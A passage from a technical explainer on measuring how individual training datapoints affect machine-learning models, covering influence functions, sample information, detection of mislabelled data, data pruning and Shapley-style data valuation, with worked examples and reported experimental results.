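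The problem also appeared in a classification task with two-dimensional inputs and a pool of 100,000 candidates. Using the BALD score to choose 50 inputs to label gave much lower accuracy than choosing them at random, because BALD kept selecting extreme inputs. Larger pools made the problem worse because they contained more of these inputs. EPIG did not have this problem.

The researchers also tested both criteria on MNIST. EPIG's advantage was greatest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG kept its advantage when the researchers had no separate sample of test inputs and drew them from the pool instead. On three smaller datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, EPIG did better than BALD in some cases and about as well in others.

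These experiments test collecting data by expected parameter gain, rather than scoring points that already have labels. But the method fails for the same reason as in the two-weight example. The score includes all changes to the parameters, even those that don't affect the test predictions.

Neither expected gain depends on whether a particular label is correct. For Gaussian-process regression, *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that the uncertainty remaining after an observation doesn't depend on the label's value, so EPIG can be computed from the inputs alone. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) instead uses an influence function to estimate how much each candidate would reduce a chosen objective, such as the test loss, and selects the one with the largest estimated reduction. The estimate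 can be positive or negative, so it can distinguish helpful candidates from harmful ones.

### Influence on particular predictions

Influence functions and related methods such as TRAK score each training example separately for each test example. Comparing these scores with a measure of overall change requires combining each training example's scores across all the test examples.

Kaiser and colleagues averaged each training image's TRAK scores over all the test images in Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and compared the averages with Laplace Sample Information. The Spearman correlation was only 0.15. A photograph of a car, wrongly included in the "radio" class, also had an unremarkable average TRAK score. They concluded that TRAK fails as a measure of an individual training example.

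Averaging TRAK scores over test images makes this comparison much less informative, because positive and negative scores cancel. A training image that strongly helps half the test images and equally harms the rest averages zero, the same as an image with no effect. An image that harms nearly all of them has a very negative average and so ranks at the bottom, although it may have moved the parameters a lot. The correlation could therefore be low even if both methods were perfectly accurate. Squaring the scores before averaging would be a fairer test, because it would measure the total size of an image's effects, as functional sample information does.

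The opposite problem arises when the overall size of an example's effect dominates its scores for particular predictions. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, observed that influence functions tend to return the same few outliers and mislabelled examples for many different test inputs. They propose dividing by the square root of the training example's influence on its own loss:

relative influence = influence on the test loss / √(influence on own loss)

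Relative influence divides ordinary influence by a quantity that, under a Laplace approximation, is proportional to √(2K). This removes the size of the parameter shift from the covariance formula and leaves the correlation ρ times a standard deviation that is the same for every training example. Suppose example A has √(2K) = 1 and a correlation of 0.2 with the test loss, while example B has √(2K) = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9. Ordinary influence ranks A first, with 0.2 against 0.09, but relative influence ranks B first because its correlation is higher.

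Barshan and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier by finding the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Ordinary influence functions returned 4,869 different images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.51. Relative influence returned 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.93. In a test on MNIST, removing the top example chosen by ordinary influence changed the parameters about ten times as much as removing the one chosen by relative influence. Ordinary influence is therefore more useful for finding examples that affect the whole model, and relative influence for explaining one prediction.

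In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues evaluated how well such methods work, using language models trained with and without the relevant sentences. To focus on the grammatical construction or fact being tested, they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct test sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one. They then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained that construction or fact.

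Results varied widely for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". It reached at most 51% for two other constructions, involving questions and words such as "anymore". For facts, the best results were 35% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

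K-FAC was the most consistent method. TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts. Using no curvature correction gave the weakest results. BM25, a formula for keyword search, found reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best influence method on questions, but did worse on the other tests.

In ordinary use, there may be no incorrect sentence to compare with. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for two of the constructions and for facts, but was not enough for reflexive pronouns or words such as "anymore".

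Some of the apparent errors may be real influences. A model could learn about "the boy hurt himself" partly from "the boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study of such indirect evidence by Dai and colleagues. Removing the most influential sentences that lacked the construction reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. For facts, the evidence is weaker. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both.

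Sindlinger and colleagues rescale gradients to ignore the size of the shift, which is also the purpose of relative influence, but a side effect is that a single name in a very short text gets more weight. Of the top sentences for facts, 22% had no finite verb, and many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

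## Which datapoints score high, and whether they are worth having

### Typical and atypical points

Most datapoints in a large dataset have little effect on the parameters. Kaiser and colleagues computed Laplace Sample Information (LSI), their estimate of sample information from fitted Gaussians, for datasets of photographs, X-rays and film reviews. Most scores were low, and a few were much higher.

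The low-scoring images were typical of their class. In CIFAR-10, the lowest-scoring birds and airplanes appeared against a blue sky, while the highest-scoring ones included ostriches facing the camera and airplanes in front of the sun. Among ImageNet photographs labelled as Australian terriers, the high-scoring images included other breeds of dog and a mushroom. In a dataset of children's chest X-rays, the high-scoring images included an X-ray of an adult woman.

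The regression formulas suggest why typical images score low and unusual or mislabeled ones score high. A typical image resembles many others in the dataset, so models trained without it still predict its label correctly, which keeps the residual small, and make similar predictions, which keeps the prediction variance small. An unusual input raises the prediction variance, and a wrong label raises the residual.

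Rarity alone can raise a score. Harutyunyan and colleagues built a dataset with two classes, deer and pets, where the pets were 4,000 dogs and only 200 cats. The cats scored higher on average than the dogs, although their labels were correct. These scores, like all of the team's results below, are functional sample information, which measures the shift in predictions rather than in weights. The team also mixed 500 handwritten digits with 500 photographs of house numbers. The house numbers, which vary more in appearance, scored much higher.

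However, variety is not always useful. Kaiser and colleagues added random noise to the image features of the healthy X-rays, and the more noise they added, the higher those X-rays scored. The noise contains no information about lungs, but it raises the scores because it makes the X-rays less alike.

### Mislabelled points

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Kaiser and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in the X-ray dataset to other classes, then recomputed all the scores. The mislabelled images scored substantially higher on average, and some scored higher than any correctly labelled image. In 2021, Harutyunyan and colleagues found a similar difference on three image tasks with 1,000 examples each, also with 10% of labels wrong.

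Human labelling mistakes raise the scores less than random ones. Kaiser and colleagues repeated the test with CIFAR-10N, where each image's label is the majority vote of several people. About 9% of these labels are wrong, according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), so there were about as many errors as in the random test. But people tend to confuse similar classes. Someone might label a dog on grass as a deer, whereas a random change could just as easily make it an airplane. A model gives the plausible wrong label a higher probability, which makes the residual smaller.

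Worthless data can also have an unremarkable score. When Kaiser and colleagues added meaningless filler text with random labels to the film reviews, the filler scored in the middle of the range, below the mislabelled reviews. The filler texts all resemble one another, so each adds little to the rest.

These tests compare averages and distributions, so they do not show how many errors a reviewer would find by checking, say, the highest-scoring 5% of a dataset. Some of those examples would be correctly labelled but unusual. Methods designed to find label errors often reduce this problem by using a score that can be positive or negative, whereas the KL divergence is never negative. One such score, the area under the margin, tracks during training how much higher the model rates the assigned label than the best alternative, and it is negative when the model rates another label higher.

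*LiLAW* (2025) compared several methods for detecting mislabelled examples on CIFAR-100 after changing half the labels at random. After three passes through the data, the area under the margin ranked a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one about 97% of the time. GraNd, a score based on the size of each example's gradient, did so only 64% of the time. GraNd is closely related to the Laplace estimate ½gᵀH⁻¹g, which would depend only on the size of the gradient if the loss curved equally in every direction. LSI takes curvature into account and retrains the model, so it might do better.

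*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tests more directly whether the sign helps. Its score sums the entropy of the model's predictions over training, counting it as positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't. This score consistently found more of the mislabeled images, with fewer false alarms, than the same score without the sign.

A label that breaks the usual pattern has high sample information because fitting it requires a larger change in the parameters. The same label has low information in *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2025), where "information" means how much a point contributes to the mutual information between inputs and labels. That paper therefore looks for errors among the points with the lowest information.

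Recurring label errors are the hardest to find. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of 400,000 labelled documents and concludes that people have to check the labels, because a detector that looks for disagreement between a model and the labels misses these errors. The boundaries between categories were never specified, so annotators repeatedly made the same mistakes, and a model trained on their labels learns the mistakes and predicts them confidently.

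The KL divergence has the same weakness. In the earlier example with ten copies of the point labelled 3, each copy has a sample information of only 0.014 nats, but the ten together have 4.35 nats. If the label 3 were a recurring mistake, a search for high individual scores would miss it.

### The effect of dataset size

A datapoint's score also depends on how much other data there is. When Kaiser and colleagues recomputed LSI on a fifth of CIFAR-10, the scores rose by about a factor of ten. Scores on two ImageNet subsets of roughly 9,500 images each were also about ten times as high as those on the full CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images.

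In linear regression, the rise should be smaller for most points that the model predicts badly. The prediction variance s² is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of datapoints, so keeping a fifth of the data multiplies it by five. If s² rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the sample information of a point with a residual of 2 rises from 0.0196 to 0.0913 nats, a factor of 4.7. A point with a residual of zero only narrows the distribution. Its sample information is roughly proportional to 1/n² and rises by a factor of 24.

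A tenfold rise lies between these two cases, so a mixture of both kinds of point could cause it. Larger residuals could also cause it, because a model trained on fewer images predicts unseen images less accurately. If the typical residual grew by about 40%, the shift part of the score would rise tenfold instead of fivefold. The reported rise is too approximate to distinguish between these explanations.

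The same score means different things in datasets of different sizes. Kaiser and colleagues use average LSI to compare the difficulty of datasets, and CIFAR-100 scores higher than CIFAR-10. But as they note, CIFAR-100 has fewer examples per class, because it spreads the same number of images over ten times as many classes. That would raise the scores even if the images were no harder to classify.

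### Training on the lowest, middle and highest thirds

Training on high-scoring data directly tests whether it is valuable. Kaiser and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 images within each class by LSI, divided each class into thirds, and trained a separate model on each third. They did this with the small probe that had produced the scores and with ResNet-9, a larger network that they trained from scratch.

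Training on the middle third gave the best test accuracy for both models. The probe fitted the lowest third almost perfectly, but was less accurate on test images than when trained on the middle third. It fitted the highest third poorly, and was more accurate on the test images than on those training images. ResNet-9 was large enough to fit the highest third eventually, but took longer than it did with the other thirds.

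The results for typical images differ between the two models. Kaiser and colleagues conclude from the probe's results that low-scoring data seems "disposable or even harmful to generalization". Yet ResNet-9 did only slightly worse with the lowest-scoring third than with the middle third, and its test accuracy was worst with the highest-scoring third. Pretraining may explain the difference. The probe starts with features that already suit typical photographs, so it learns little from seeing more of them, whereas ResNet-9 has to learn all its features from its training images.

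Kaiser and colleagues compared the three thirds with a model that always predicts the most common class, which is very easy to beat. A random third of the images would have been a more informative comparison, because it can be chosen without computing LSI and includes both typical and unusual examples. Without that comparison, the results do not establish that choosing the middle third by LSI is better than choosing at random.

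### Removing data in order of score

In a 2021 experiment, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, and retrained it after removing a growing share of the training examples, chosen either by score or at random. Removing the lowest-scoring examples had little effect on test accuracy at first, while removing the highest-scoring ones lowered it the most.

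Once more than 80% of the data was gone, the order reversed, and removing the lowest-scoring examples did more harm than removing the same number of high-scoring ones. This left only the highest-scoring examples, some of which were outliers. Removing the highest-scoring examples instead left mostly typical digits, which made a better small training set. Removing a large number of typical examples was also worse than removing the same number at random.

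Harutyunyan and colleagues found that the same scores were also useful for choosing training data for a different network, one with two hidden layers. The results were almost identical, but both networks were small and similar in design, and the task was easy.

In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) tested two scores that do not use the KL divergence. The EL2N score is the size of the error in a model's predicted probabilities early in training, averaged over several initialisations. It resembles the residual in the regression formulas but does not include the prediction variance. The forgetting score counts how often a network misclassifies an example it had previously classified correctly.

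Freese and Theunissen could remove about 90% of their MNIST training set and 40% of their CIFAR-10 training set, starting with the lowest scores, with negligible loss of accuracy. Removing the same proportions at random did nearly as well, with accuracy only about two percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and a smaller difference on MNIST. When very little data remained, random removal gave better accuracy than either score. They suggest that examples that are redundant in a large dataset become important in a small one, and that a very small training set needs a mixture of easy and hard examples.

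Label errors change which examples are worth keeping. After Freese and Theunissen randomly replaced many training labels, removing the lowest-scoring examples first made accuracy collapse, because the mislabelled examples had high scores and stayed in the dataset until last. Removing the highest-scoring examples first raised accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the EL2N score then worked about as well as a ranking made by knowing which labels were wrong.

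Whether to keep or discard high-scoring examples therefore depends on how many labels are wrong and how much data will remain. This also applies to the KL divergence, which is high for both errors and rare but correct examples. A signed score makes the decision easier. For example, *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) separately estimates how much each training example encourages correct and incorrect answers, then removes examples that do little to encourage correct answers or a lot to encourage incorrect ones.

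### Why scores do not add up

A score measures the effect of one datapoint with all the others held fixed, so we cannot use it to predict the effect of removing a group. In the running example, the point with input 2 and label 4 has a residual of 2 and a prediction variance of 1. The table gives the scores for one copy of this point and for two identical copies.

| Change to the training set | Leave-one-in influence (nats) | Sample information (nats) |
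|---|---|---|
| Add one copy | 1.153 | 0.597 |
| Add a second copy when one is already present | 0.214 | 0.147 |
| Add both copies at once | 3.117 | 1.105 |

The first copy reduces the residual to 1 and the prediction variance to 0.5, so the second copy has less to change. Yet the leave-one-in influence of the pair is more than twice that of one copy. Adding both copies moves the mean weight from 1 to 1.67, compared with 1.5 for a single copy. It also narrows the final distribution, and leave-one-in influence measures the shift relative to that distribution.

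A group can also score less than any of its members alone. A point with input 2 and label 0 has a residual of −2, so it scores 1.153 nats too. If we add it together with the point labelled 4, their effects on the mean cancel, and the pair scores 0.451 nats from the narrowing alone.

The variance rule gives a general explanation. The loss on a pair is the sum of two losses, and the variance of a sum is

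Var0[ℓ₁ + ℓ₂] = Var0[ℓ₁] + Var0[ℓ₂] + 2 Cov0(ℓ₁, ℓ₂)

Individual scores contain only the variances, but a pair's score also depends on the covariance between its two datapoints. Identical copies have the largest possible covariance, and for small shifts the pair scores about four times as much as one copy. The covariance is usually negative for points that pull the parameters in opposite directions. The definition extends easily to groups, but there are too many possible groups to score them all, since 1,000 datapoints already form 499,500 pairs.

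Recomputing the scores after each removal solves part of the problem. When both copies are in the training set, each has a leave-one-in influence of 0.214 nats. If a researcher scores the dataset once and removes everything below 0.3, she removes both copies, and the model loses everything they taught it. If she removes one copy and then recomputes, the other copy's score rises to 1.153 nats and she keeps it. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried this on the handwritten digits, removing 5% of the examples at a time and recomputing the scores in between. Recomputing greatly improved accuracy when they removed a large share of the data.

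Recomputing scores is slow for methods that retrain the model for every point. Removing 80% of a dataset in steps of 5% of its original size would take 16 rounds of scoring, and one round of LSI on CIFAR-10 took about 18 hours. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) describes methods that need less compute and update their scores while a model is training. They also address a separate problem, that a ranking from one stage of training may be out of date at a later stage.

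*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) describes another approach, a 2023 method by Yang and colleagues that chooses the whole group at once. It estimates how removing each point would change the parameters, adds these changes as vectors, and looks for the group of a given size with the smallest total change. This accounts for points whose effects cancel, such as those with labels 4 and 0. But each estimate assumes that all the other points stay, so the total can badly underestimate the effect of removing a set of copies. With ten copies of the point with input 1 and label 3, removing one copy lowers the mean weight by 0.044. Multiplying by ten predicts a fall of 0.44, but removing all ten lowers it by 1.43.

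### Averaging over random subsets

Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest measuring a point's contribution when it is added to a random subset of the data, instead of to all the rest. A duplicate would then score higher, because many subsets would not contain its copy. In the two-copy example, the leave-one-in influence of each copy is 1.153 nats without the other copy and 0.214 nats with it, so the average is 0.684 nats if the two cases are equally likely.

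This idea comes from Data Shapley, which applies a rule from game theory for dividing a profit among players. It requires a utility function U, which assigns a number to any training set, usually the accuracy or loss of the resulting model on validation data. Imagine adding the datapoints to an empty training set in a random order. The Shapley value of a datapoint z is its average contribution over all possible orders:

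value of z = average of [ U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S) ]

Here S is the set of points that came before z. Suppose the correct value at input 2 is 4, and utility is the fall in expected loss there. One copy of the point with label 4 lowers the loss from 2.5 to 0.75, and the second lowers it to 0.389. Whichever copy comes first contributes 1.75, and the other contributes 0.361. Each copy's Shapley value is the average, 1.056, and the two values add up to the total fall of 2.111. Leave-one-out would assign each copy only 0.361, and these two values together make up about a third of the total.

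KL scores averaged over subsets do not add up to the score for the whole set. The two averages of 0.684 sum to 1.367 nats, far below the pair's 3.117, because each divergence is measured from a different starting distribution. If the utility were the divergence from p0, the values would add up, at 1.559 nats per copy, but they would still not distinguish useful data from harmful data. Data Shapley does distinguish them because its utility measures performance, so a datapoint that makes the model worse has a negative value.

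A related measure, the Banzhaf value, gives equal weight to every subset. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) uses one ranking both to select the highest-valued points for training and to flag the lowest 5% as probable label errors. The KL divergence can't serve both purposes because it is unsigned.

Averaging over subsets normally requires training many models. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* avoids this by calculating a datapoint's value at each training step. At each step, the utility of a subset of the batch is how much the validation loss would fall if the model were updated on that subset alone. To a first approximation, a datapoint's value is the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient and the gradient of the validation loss. The method adds these values over all the steps that used the datapoint. A second-order version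 also includes the datapoint's interaction with the rest of the batch, so similar examples split the value between them.

This method was applied to GPT-2's training on the Pile, a large collection of text that its creators had already filtered. About 16% of the text had negative values, and much of it was visibly noisy. Removing the text with negative values made training faster and improved the final model. General text contributed most early in training, while text related to the validation task mattered more later. But the method values each datapoint using the weights from the actual run, so it does not capture cases in which leaving a datapoint out would have sent training in a different direction.
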